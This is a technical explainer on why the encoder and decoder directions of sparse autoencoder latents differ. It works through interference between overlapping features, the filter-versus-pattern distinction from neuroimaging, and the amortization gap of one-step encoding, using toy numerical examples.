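# Why the Encoder and Decoder Directions of Sparse Autoencoder Latents Differ, and Which to Interpret

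## What the encoder and the decoder of a sparse autoencoder do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it on the internal activity of a larger model, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each hidden unit, or latent, has an encoder direction, which determines when the latent switches on and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the SAE's output while it is on. In trained SAEs, these two vectors often point in clearly different directions, which researchers usually attribute mainly to overlap between features. The difference matters when describing what a latent stands for, because a good description of what switches it on may be a poor description of what it adds.

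The method came to language models in 2023, when two groups published within weeks of each other. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), from Anthropic, trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied them to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reported an SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4.

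### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, this vector has 512 entries, so it is a point in 512-dimensional space.

A feature is a property, such as "this text is in Arabic script", that researchers assume the model represents as a direction in activation space. When the property is present, the activation vector has a component along that direction, which is larger when the property is more strongly present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, which it calls superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with some of the others. The overlap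 between two features is the dot product of their directions, each taken to have length 1.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is present, at strength *t*, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. The last two are interference, meaning false signals that the first feature produces on the detectors for the other two. Because they are negative here, replacing negative numbers with zero removes them, and the plane can represent three features without error when only one is present at a time. But if all three are present at equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is present. Superposition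 therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present at a time.

Toy networks learn such arrangements. SAEs rest on the hypothesis that language models do too. If an activation vector is a sum of a few steps along directions drawn from a very long list, an SAE might be able to learn the list.

### The equations and the loss

Take an activation vector *x* with *n* entries and an SAE with *m* latents, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*. Latent *i* has an encoder direction *e*ᵢ, a bias *b*ᵢ and a decoder direction *d*ᵢ. The SAE computes

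zᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ

fᵢ = σ(zᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

The number zᵢ is the pre-activation, fᵢ is the strength at which the latent fires, x̂ is the reconstruction and *c* is a constant offset. (Many SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, also subtract *c* from *x* before encoding.)

SAE designs differ most in the function σ. ReLU keeps positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs. JumpReLU keeps a pre-activation only if it exceeds a positive threshold, learned separately for each latent. TopK keeps the *k* largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.

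Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss of the form

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the coefficient λ. With an L1 penalty, S(f) is the sum of the firing strengths; with an L0 penalty, it is the number of latents that fire. TopK SAEs don't need this penalty because *k* fixes how many latents fire.

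L1 is the easier of the two to train with, but it penalizes the size of firing strengths as well as their number, so it pushes every firing strength below the value that would reconstruct best. Training could also reduce the L1 penalty without changing any output, by shrinking the encoder vectors and lengthening the decoder vectors by the same factor. The usual remedy is to hold each decoder direction at length 1 and leave the encoder direction's length unconstrained.

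The word "decoder" has two senses in this literature, which causes confusion. In the theory of superposition, a "decoder" is any procedure that recovers feature values from an activation vector. In an SAE, the encoder does this job, as Shi and colleagues note. Below, "encoder" and "decoder" always refer to the parts of the SAE.

### One activation through two latents

This example uses a toy SAE with two latents, JumpReLU thresholds of 1, and activation vectors of two numbers. The offset *c* is zero, and the input is *x* = (3.6, 0.8).

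| Step | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | (1, −0.75) | (0, 1.25) |
| Dot product with *x* | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| After adding the bias, −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| After the threshold, 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Decoder direction | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Scaled write | (2.5, 0) | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is (2.5, 0), which differs from the input by (1.1, 0.8), a squared error of 1.85. With a ReLU instead of the threshold, latent 2 would fire at 0.5 and add (0.3, 0.4) to the reconstruction. This would reduce the squared error to 0.80 but make a second latent active. Under an L0 penalty with coefficient λ, the reconstruction with one active latent has the lower loss whenever λ is above 1.05.

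This example also shows why bias and threshold are separate parameters. The input is exactly 3 times the first decoder direction plus 1 times the second, so the ideal firing strengths are 3 and 1, but the bias reduces both by 0.5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a ReLU SAE can silence weak, spurious responses only by lowering the bias, and that a lower bias makes every genuine response too small. A threshold removes weak responses without shrinking strong ones. With biases of zero and thresholds of 1.5, latent 1 would fire at its full 3.0, latent 2 would stay silent, and the squared error would be 1.00.

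A larger value in the second coordinate makes latent 1 fire less, because its encoder direction has −0.75 in that position. Its decoder direction has 0 there, so someone who knew only the decoder direction could not tell that the second coordinate affects latent 1.

### Tied and untied weights

An SAE has tied weights if its design forces each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be the same vector. With untied weights, training adjusts the two directions separately, so they may differ. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of the Cunningham team, explains that when an activation lies far along some direction X, a tied SAE adds a term along X to its reconstruction, whereas an untied SAE may add a term along some other direction Y.

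Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder weights. They expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be the same or nearly the same. Tying also halved the memory needed for the weights and left only one direction to interpret. Bricken and colleagues left the weights untied and found that the two directions differed. Which choice gives better latents is a separate question, since tying changes both an SAE's errors and its number of parameters.

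### The encoder-decoder cosine

The standard measure of how much a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, which is useful because encoder vectors may have any length. Both latents in the example have a cosine of 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. This value is realistic, since *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports layer averages of about 0.8 for one family of SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-9B, with lower values in early layers and in SAEs for another model.

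Judging such a number requires knowing what cosine two unrelated vectors would have. If both point in random directions in *n* dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector, scaled to length 1. This coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the *n* coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/*n*. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.044 for *n* = 512. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates the same baseline for 768 dimensions, 0.036, and notes that over 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero. *Axis Tour* (2024) derives the same spread without requiring uniformly random directions, for vectors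 with independent coordinates of mean zero, in the limit of large *n* and under mild conditions.

Intuitions from two dimensions are unreliable in high dimensions. In 512 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is more than eleven standard deviations above chance, even though the angle is 60 degrees. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can therefore be strongly related but far from interchangeable. This baseline assumes that vectors can point anywhere in the space. If an SAE's vectors lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, chance cosines are larger, because their standard deviation is one over the square root of the subspace's dimension.

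The cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions before training depends on how the SAE is initialized. Gao and colleagues start each encoder direction as a copy of the decoder direction, so every latent begins with a cosine of 1 and any gap develops during training. Bricken and colleagues used a standard random initialization, so the cosine starts near zero and training has to align the two directions. The exceptions were latents that had stopped firing for a long stretch. Bricken and colleagues reset both vectors of such a latent to point along an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, which set its cosine to 1 in the middle of training.

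### Encoder direction, firing pattern and decoder direction

When people talk about what a latent "means", they may be referring to its encoder direction, its decoder direction, or its firing pattern, which is the set of inputs that activate it and how strongly each one does. The encoder direction is a vector, as is the decoder direction, so it is a different object from the firing pattern, though the two are easy to confuse because the encoder produces the firing.

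A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The encoder direction determines only the tilt of this boundary, while the bias and threshold determine where it lies. If the bias of latent 1 is lowered from −0.5 to −3, the latent no longer fires on *x* = (3.6, 0.8), although its encoder direction is unchanged. The firing pattern also depends on which activations the model produces, and therefore on the texts that the researcher runs through it.

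In a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents' pre-activations. We can show this by keeping the two latents of the example and their biases, but replacing the thresholds with TopK at *k* = 1. On the activation (1.2, 1.6), latent 2 has a pre-activation of 1.5 and latent 1 has −0.5, so latent 2 fires. On (4.2, 1.6), latent 2's pre-activation is still 1.5, but latent 1's is 2.5, so only latent 1 fires. With the original JumpReLU thresholds, latent 2 would fire on both.

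Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a latent as a pair of its firing strength as a function of the input and its decoder direction. They prove that how similar two latents are in one half of the pair does not constrain how similar they are in the other, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. For example, two latents can share a decoder direction but never fire together, if one fires on half of the inputs where a feature occurs and the other fires on the rest. Two latents can also have perpendicular decoder directions but always fire together in fixed proportion, if each writes one part of a single vector.

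Training an SAE can produce many latents that share an encoder direction but have different decoder directions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, found that more than half of the latents in his SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that nearly all of these rare latents shared an encoder direction but not a decoder direction. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. He could not interpret the shared encoder direction. Bricken and colleagues suspected that their own group of very rare latents was an artifact of SAE training, so this case is a poor guide to ordinary latents.

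An ordinary latent can need two descriptions as well. Cunningham and colleagues examined a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the activation mainly made "s" less likely as the next token. "Apostrophe" describes when the latent fires and "an s comes next" describes its effect, and the two fit together, as in "let's". Bricken and colleagues held that a useful decomposition should let us describe both when each latent is active and what it changes later in the model, and that the two descriptions should be consistent. Their training loss measured only reconstruction and sparsity, so the latents were not trained for their effects on the model's output. They could therefore use those effects to independently check descriptions based on when the latents fire.

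## Theory: why the best detector of a feature is not the feature's own direction

The usual explanation for the difference between a latent's encoder and decoder directions also dates from 2023. Bricken and colleagues noticed that when several latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were further apart. For example, three latents for different kinds of base64 text, which is binary data written as letters and digits, had decoder directions that were close together, while their encoder directions, though still similar, tilted away from one another. They concluded that the tilt reduces crosstalk, so that each kind of base64 text activates the wrong latents less.

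In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Nanda suggested that each feature has two directions. The representation direction is what the feature adds to the activation when it is present, and the detection direction is what we should project the activation onto to measure how strongly the feature is present. The two are the same if all representation directions are perpendicular, but superposition makes that impossible. The encoder direction therefore has to account for interference from similar features, while the decoder direction only has to match what the feature adds. This is the interference hypothesis, and we can derive it exactly for two features.

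### Two overlapping features

Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be feature directions of length 1 with overlap *c*, and let the activation be *x* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the strengths of the two features. We want a vector *e* whose dot product with *x* is *a*₁. That dot product is

e · x = a₁(e · d₁) + a₂(e · d₂)

and it equals *a*₁ for all strengths only if e · d₁ = 1 and e · d₂ = 0. The feature's own direction meets the first condition but not the second, because d₁ · d₂ = c. Subtracting *c* times *d*₂ fixes this. The vector d₁ − c·d₂ has a dot product of zero with *d*₂ and of 1 − c² with *d*₁, so the detector we want is

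e₁ = (d₁ − c·d₂) / (1 − c²)

Its length works out as 1/√(1 − c²). Since its dot product with *d*₁ is 1, the cosine between the two is

cos(e₁, d₁) = √(1 − c²)

In more than two dimensions this detector isn't unique, because adding any vector perpendicular to both features to it leaves the reading unchanged. But *e*₁ is the shortest exact detector, so it picks up the least noise if the activation also contains noise that is equally strong in every direction.

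The toy SAE in the previous section follows this formula. Its decoder directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), overlap by 0.6, and the formula gives the encoder directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Each encoder direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its decoder direction. If the overlap were only 0.1, the cosine would be 0.995, and a single neighbour would have to overlap by 0.87 to bring it down to 0.5.

The table compares the exact detector for feature 1 with two cheaper ones, all followed by a ReLU.

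| Features present | Exact detector | *d*₁ as detector | *d*₁ with a bias of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Feature 1 at strength 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 2 at strength 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Feature 2 at strength 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Both at strength 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

Using *d*₁ to detect feature 1 gives a false reading of 0.6 when only feature 2 is present. A bias of −0.6 removes that reading, but it also shrinks genuine readings, as in the previous section, and reduces the reading to zero when feature 1 has strength 0.5. The false reading returns when feature 2 is stronger.

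*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) derives the best bias for a latent whose encoder and decoder directions are the same unit vector. It is minus the average interference the latent receives on the inputs where it fires. Suppose feature 2 is present, at strength 1, on half of the inputs that contain feature 1. The average interference is then 0.3, and a bias of −0.3 makes the readings correct on average. But each reading is still wrong, at 0.7 when feature 1 is alone and 1.3 when feature 2 is also present. Shortening the encoder vector has the same drawback, and only changing its direction removes the interference on each input.

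### Many neighbours

One neighbour at 0.6 is an extreme case. Suppose instead that feature 1 has *n* neighbours, perpendicular to one another, and overlaps each of them by *c*. The exact detector subtracts *c* times every neighbour, and the same calculation gives

cos(e₁, d₁) = √(1 − n·c²)

With 75 neighbours at an overlap of 0.1, *n*·*c*² is 0.75 and the cosine is 0.5, even though no single neighbour is close to the feature. At 100 neighbours the formula gives zero, because *d*₁ is then a combination of its neighbours and no linear detector can separate it from them.

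The cosine depends heavily on the assumption that the neighbours are perpendicular to one another. In general, it equals the length of the part of *d*₁ that no combination of its neighbours can reproduce. If the 75 neighbours also overlap one another by 0.1, the squared length that they can reproduce falls from 0.75 to 0.75/8.4, or about 0.09, and the cosine rises to 0.95. This happens because the neighbours share a component, and subtracting it once removes most of the interference.

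A cosine of 0.5 is not by itself evidence that a latent has close relatives, because many unrelated features can also lower the cosine that far. A random direction in 512 dimensions has, on average, a fraction *n*/512 of its squared length inside the space spanned by *n* other random directions. A detector with zero response to 384 other random features would therefore have a cosine of about 0.5 with its own feature.

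How many features the detector really has to cancel depends on how many are present at once. For a fixed set of active features, with their directions as the columns of a matrix *D*, Costa and Tolooshams give the exact detectors as the columns of

W = D(DᵀD)⁻¹

which reduces to the formula for *e*₁ when there are two. A different set of active features has different exact detectors. An SAE has only one encoder direction per latent, so it has to compromise among them.

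### The best detector for noisy data

Real activations also contain variation that no feature in the list accounts for. No detector is then exact, and the natural replacement is the linear detector with the smallest average squared error. With all variables measured from their averages, this least-squares detector is

e = Σₓ⁻¹ Cov[x, a₁]

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations and Cov[x, a₁] is the vector of covariances between each entry of the activation and the feature's strength. If the features and the noise are uncorrelated, Cov[x, a₁] is just a multiple of *d*₁. The inverse covariance then does all the tilting, by shrinking the components along which activations vary a lot and enlarging those along which they vary little.

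For our two features, with noise of variance *s*² in every direction and a variance of *v* in the strength of feature 2, the detector points along

d₁ − c · v/(v + s²) · d₂

Without noise, this is the exact detector again. With more noise the correction gets smaller, because tilting away from *d*₂ also loses some of the signal. At an overlap of 0.6 and *v* = 1, the cosine between the detector and *d*₁ goes from 0.8 without noise to 0.84 at *s*² = 0.1 and 0.96 at *s*² = 1. The correction is also small when feature 2 is rare. If it occurs on one token in a thousand, at strength 1, its variance is about 0.001, and noise with a variance of 0.01 reduces the correction to 9% of its full size.

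Overlap produces no tilt if activations vary equally in all directions, because Σₓ is then a multiple of the identity matrix and the least-squares detector is parallel to *d*₁. The three directions at 120 degrees in the previous section are an example, provided that the three features are uncorrelated and equally variable. Tilting a detector away from one neighbour would tilt it towards the other. For interference to explain the tilt, the overlapping feature directions must also be unevenly spread, or few enough features must be active for the detector to have room to turn. Bricken and colleagues did find uneven spread. Their latents formed clumps of related directions, rather than the roughly regular arrangement they had expected from features repelling one another.

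### Filters and patterns in neuroimaging

Neuroscientists had run into the same problem with brain recordings. Each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of sources, and researchers train linear classifiers to recover one of them, such as the signal for an imagined hand movement. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues argued in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) that an electrode can have a large weight without recording the signal at all, although researchers had commonly taken a large weight as a sign that it does.

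Their simplest example has two channels. The first records the signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1), even though the second channel contains no signal. The two-feature formula applies here. The signal's direction is (1, 0) and the distractor's lies along (1, 1), so their overlap is 0.71, and the cosine between the signal's direction and the best weights is also 0.71. In a second example, the optimal classifier puts twice as much weight on a channel with no information about the class as on the channel with that information.

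Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the vector that describes how the signal shows up across the channels a pattern. A filter has to amplify its signal and suppress everything else, and its individual weights don't reveal which of the two jobs they are doing. To recover the patterns, they give the formula

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

in which the columns of *W* are the filters, Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the filters' outputs, and the columns of *A* are the patterns. For a single filter *w* this means that the pattern is proportional to Σₓ*w*. Multiplying by the covariance undoes the inverse covariance in the least-squares detector.

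They tested the distinction on EEG recordings of people at rest. Physics provides an independent check here, because one small source in the brain produces a smooth and predictable pattern on the scalp. For the five components they extracted, a single source fit the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the best correlations for the filters were 0.27 to 0.56. Neuroimaging researchers still use the formula, for instance in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

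The difference can be just as large in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the formula to 150 probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's internal states. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the averages of the two classes. Retraining a probe on different questions also changed the weights much more than the pattern.

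A latent's encoder direction is a filter, and we can reasonably treat its decoder direction as a pattern. Haufe and colleagues show that their formula for patterns gives the matrix that best reconstructs the data from the filters' outputs, in the least-squares sense. Apart from any constraint on its length, the decoder is trained for the same goal, which is to reconstruct activations from the latents' firing strengths. This supports Nanda's view that the decoder direction is closer to the feature, but Haufe and colleagues caution that a pattern is only as good as the signal its filter extracts. If a latent fires on the wrong inputs, its decoder direction will describe something other than the intended feature.

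### Overlap and co-occurrence

Two features can be related in two ways that are easily confused. "French" and "legal text" might have similar directions, or they might often be present in the same documents, and neither implies the other. Costa and Tolooshams separate these by measuring the joint contribution of two latents to the reconstruction as a product of three numbers: the overlap of their decoder directions, how often they fire together, and the average product of their firing strengths when they do.

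The exact detector depends only on the overlap between the feature directions. Its conditions, e · d₁ = 1 and e · d₂ = 0, contain no probabilities, so as long as the directions are linearly independent and there is no noise, the same detector is exact whether the features occur together on 1% of inputs or on 90%. If the directions are perpendicular, the detector for French is the French direction, regardless of how many French documents are contracts.

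Co-occurrence affects patterns if we calculate them one at a time. Suppose the two features have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. The pattern from the exact detector for feature 1 alone is then *d*₁ + 0.5*d*₂, because feature 2 tends to be higher when feature 1 is. Including both filters in the formula removes the 0.5*d*₂ term. An SAE decoder fits all the latents jointly, which also keeps other features out of a latent's decoder direction, but only if those features have accurate latents of their own.

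When there is noise, co-occurrence also moves the detector, in the opposite direction from overlap. If two perpendicular features each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.5 and the noise variance is 1, the least-squares detector for feature 1 tilts towards feature 2, with a cosine of 0.96 to *d*₁, because the presence of feature 2 is evidence for feature 1. The effects of overlap and co-occurrence can cancel, so a cosine of 1 does not prove that a feature has no overlapping neighbours. For example, with an overlap of 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.9, the best linear detector is exactly parallel to *d*₁.

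In the extreme case, where two features always occur together in a fixed proportion, no method that sees only activations could tell them apart. Co-occurrence also matters when an SAE has too few latents, or too few active ones, to represent every feature separately. As a baseline, *Feature Hedging* (2025) trains a single latent on two perpendicular features that occur independently. The latent learned one feature, with none of the other mixed into its encoder or decoder direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) studies a toy model with five features, where the SAE could use an average of only 1.8 active latents per input although an average of 2.0 features were present. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the decoder directions of the latents for those four included some of it. With a negative correlation they included some of its opposite, and with no correlation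 they included none of it. The interference hypothesis doesn't cover this case, in which decoder directions move away from the features their latents represent.

### Predictions for SAE weights, and what they leave out

If interference causes the gap, the weights of a trained SAE should roughly satisfy the detector's two conditions. Each latent's encoder direction should have a dot product of about 1 with its own decoder direction and about 0 with the decoder directions of latents that fire alongside it. A commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that the first condition holds for the ordinary latents in a plot by Bricken and colleagues. This is weak evidence, because tied encoder and decoder vectors of length 1 would also have a dot product of 1.

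The second half is more demanding, and Costa and Tolooshams checked it on SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on Pythia-160M. In untied SAEs, when two latents often fired strongly together, their decoder directions tended to have a positive dot product, but the dot product between one latent's encoder direction and the other's decoder direction stayed close to zero. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which would not occur if the encoder directions were merely noisy copies of the decoder directions. They add that their distributions don't show that the conditions hold exactly for every set of active latents.

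The theory also predicts lower cosines for latents with closer neighbours, a correlation that *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports. More specifically, it predicts that the encoder direction is a combination of the latent's own decoder direction and those of its neighbours. If we rescale the encoder direction to have a dot product of 1 with its own decoder direction and subtract that decoder direction, the remainder should be a combination of the parts of the neighbours' directions that are perpendicular to the latent's own. For a single neighbour with positive overlap, the remainder should point exactly opposite to that perpendicular part. In the toy SAE, the remainder for latent 1 is (0, −0.75), and the perpendicular part of its neighbour is (0, 0.8). A low cosine with a tilt in an unrelated direction would be evidence against interference as the cause.

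None of these derivations includes a sparsity penalty, so they can't explain why the encoder tilts away from the feature directions and the decoder doesn't. Suppose we swap the two roles in the toy SAE, so that the encoder uses the feature directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the decoder uses (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). With no biases or thresholds, the reconstruction is still perfect. An input with only feature 1 at strength 1 gives firing strengths of 1 and 0.6, and the two writes sum to (1, 0). But two latents now fire for one feature. The original arrangement is better because it is sparser. A sparsity penalty in the loss can also have other effects on both directions, including absorption.

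A threshold, by contrast, can make a tilt unnecessary. If features 1 and 2 never occur together and both have strengths close to 1, then *d*₁ with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.7 detects feature 1 perfectly despite the overlap of 0.6. Feature 1 gives a reading of about 1, which passes the threshold, while feature 2 gives about 0.6, which the threshold sets to zero. Co-occurrence does matter here, because when both features appear, the reading rises to about 1.6 and the threshold no longer removes feature 2's contribution.

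The largest omission is superposition. When there are more features than dimensions, their directions can't be linearly independent, so exact linear detectors for all of them can't exist. Suppose there are *m* features in *n* dimensions, and each has a linear detector that gives 1 for its own feature at strength 1. The *m* × *m* table of every detector's output for every feature has a rank of at most *n*, so the squares of a detector's false readings (its outputs for other features) add up to at least *m*/*n* − 1, averaged over the detectors. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, this minimum is 7, or a typical false reading of 0.04 from each of the other features. With 20 other features present at strength 1, and false readings that are as often negative as positive, the total error would be around 0.18. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) calculates this unavoidable crosstalk for given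 decoder matrices, and how many features can be active before recovery by a linear map plus a bias becomes impossible.

If the feature directions are evenly spread, detectors parallel to them already reach this minimum, so tilting the detectors cannot improve them. But the limit applies only to detectors that use the same vector on every input. Only a few features are present on any single input, and if we knew which ones, and their directions were linearly independent, we could compute their strengths exactly.

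## Theory: how one-step encoding differs from exact sparse inference

Working out which features are present in an activation, and how strongly, is a search problem. An SAE encoder doesn't search, but computes all the firing strengths in one step. Sparse coding, an older method that SAEs approximate according to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), searches separately for every input. If we hold the decoder directions fixed and run only this search, we get exact sparse inference. With the decoder directions as the columns of a matrix *D*, and leaving out the constant offset, it returns the code

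f\*(x) = the f ≥ 0 that minimizes ½‖x − Df‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

where the code *f* lists the firing strengths of all the latents. This is the version with an L1 penalty. Counting active latents instead would be closer to what researchers want, but Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that this makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

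A standard algorithm for the L1 version starts with every latent at zero. At each step it subtracts the current reconstruction from the activation and computes the dot product of the remainder with every decoder direction. It adds a fraction of each result to the corresponding latent, subtracts a small constant for the penalty and sets negative values to zero. In the first step the remainder is the whole activation, so that step is a one-step encoder with parallel encoder and decoder directions. Later steps correct its output, because once a latent accounts for part of the activation, that part no longer adds to the dot products for latents with similar decoder directions.

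Statisticians call the SAE's one-step encoding amortized inference, because one round of training replaces a separate optimization for every input. The amortization gap is the loss that results when the trained encoder returns a different code than exact sparse inference would.

### An example with three directions

Take an SAE in two dimensions with three decoder directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, and consider only inputs (x₁, x₂) without negative entries. A code reconstructs the input exactly if

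f₁ + f₃/√2 = x₁  and  f₂ + f₃/√2 = x₂

Adding up the firing strengths gives

f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = x₁ + x₂ − (√2 − 1)f₃

so the L1 total falls as latent 3 takes over more of the input. It can do so until latent 1 or latent 2 reaches zero. The exact code with the lowest L1 total is therefore

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

f₃ = √2 · min(x₁, x₂)

The code given by the formula at the start of the section approaches this one as λ goes to zero. A larger λ shrinks the strengths. On the input (3, 1), the code is (2, 0, 1.41) in the limit and (1.94, 0, 1.36) at λ = 0.1.

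Latent 1's strength is a ReLU of a linear function, so a one-step encoder with direction (1, −1) can compute it exactly. The cosine between this direction and the decoder direction *d*₁ is 0.71. Exact inference can therefore require the two directions to differ, and making them equal would reduce the encoder's accuracy. The difference is the interference correction from the previous section, with *d*₃ as the neighbour. The overlap between *d*₁ and *d*₃ is 0.71, and the two-feature formula gives (1, −1).

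By contrast, no encoder direction and bias can reproduce latent 3's correct strengths, which are √2 at (1, 1) but 0 at both (2, 0) and (0, 2). A ReLU of a linear function is convex, meaning that its value at the midpoint between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Since (1, 1) is the midpoint between (2, 0) and (0, 2), a ReLU that was 0 at those two points would also be 0 at (1, 1).

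Using a threshold or TopK doesn't help, because when a JumpReLU or TopK latent fires, its activation is still a single linear function of the input. Latent 3 needs two different linear functions, √2·x₂ where x₁ is larger and √2·x₁ where x₂ is larger.

Suppose we still fit an encoder to the three unit inputs, each a single decoder direction at strength 1. For latent 3, the ReLU encoder 2.41·(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the correct activation on all three. So does a JumpReLU encoder with direction *d*₃, no bias and a threshold of 0.8.

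| Input | Exact code (latents 1, 2, 3) | Latent 3, fitted ReLU | Latent 3, fitted JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| (3, 1) | (2, 0, 1.41) | 7.24 | 2.83 |

Doubling the input (1, 0) makes both encoders fail. Latent 3 should be inactive at (2, 0), but the ReLU encoder gives it an activation of 2.41. If latent 1 correctly has an activation of 2, the reconstruction is (3.71, 1.71), with a squared error of 5.83, higher than the error of 4 from outputting (0, 0). The JumpReLU encoder's reconstruction is (3, 1), with a squared error of 2.

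Training on a wider range of inputs would produce a compromise with smaller errors on average, but could not remove them. We could remove them by adding a second step, computing latent 1's strength first and subtracting its contribution from the input. Then (2, 0) becomes (0, 0) and (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), and their dot products with *d*₃ are 0 and 1.41, the correct values.

Both fitted encoders for latent 3 point along *d*₃, so their encoder-decoder cosine is 1, yet latent 3 fires wrongly. Latent 1 has a cosine of 0.71 but can be exactly right. The cosine is therefore no evidence of how large the amortization gap is.

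### Why one step cannot recover every sparse code

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem concerns *N* features in *M* dimensions, with *M* smaller than *N* and at most *K* features present at a time. It makes three assumptions:

- *K* is at least 2, and any combination of up to *K* features can occur.
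- The feature directions have the restricted isometry property, which means that adding up a few of them, at any strengths, gives a vector of about the length it would have if they were perpendicular.
- *M* is at least about *K* log(*N*/*K*).

The last two assumptions make the problem solvable in principle, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* explains (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). If two different codes with *K* active features gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2*K* non-zero entries and would give the zero vector. The restricted isometry property, applied to codes of that size, rules this out. The theorem states that, under these assumptions, an SAE whose encoder is one linear map followed by a nonlinearity must have a non-zero amortization gap.

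In the proof, the encoder first receives each feature alone, and its pre-activations form an *N* × *N* table with a row for each feature and a column for each latent. The diagonal must contain the correct strengths, and every other entry must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes it. The encoder then receives two features together. Their rows add because the encoder is linear up to the ReLU. The first feature's latent was already correct, so the second feature must add zero to it. This holds for every pair, so all the off-diagonal entries must be zero. Such a table has rank *N*, but the activations have only *M* dimensions, which limits the rank to *M*.

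Adding a bias doesn't fix the encoder if strengths vary, because a latent can be correct at every strength only if its bias is zero. The argument also applies to JumpReLU and TopK, since both leave the pre-activation unchanged when a latent fires.

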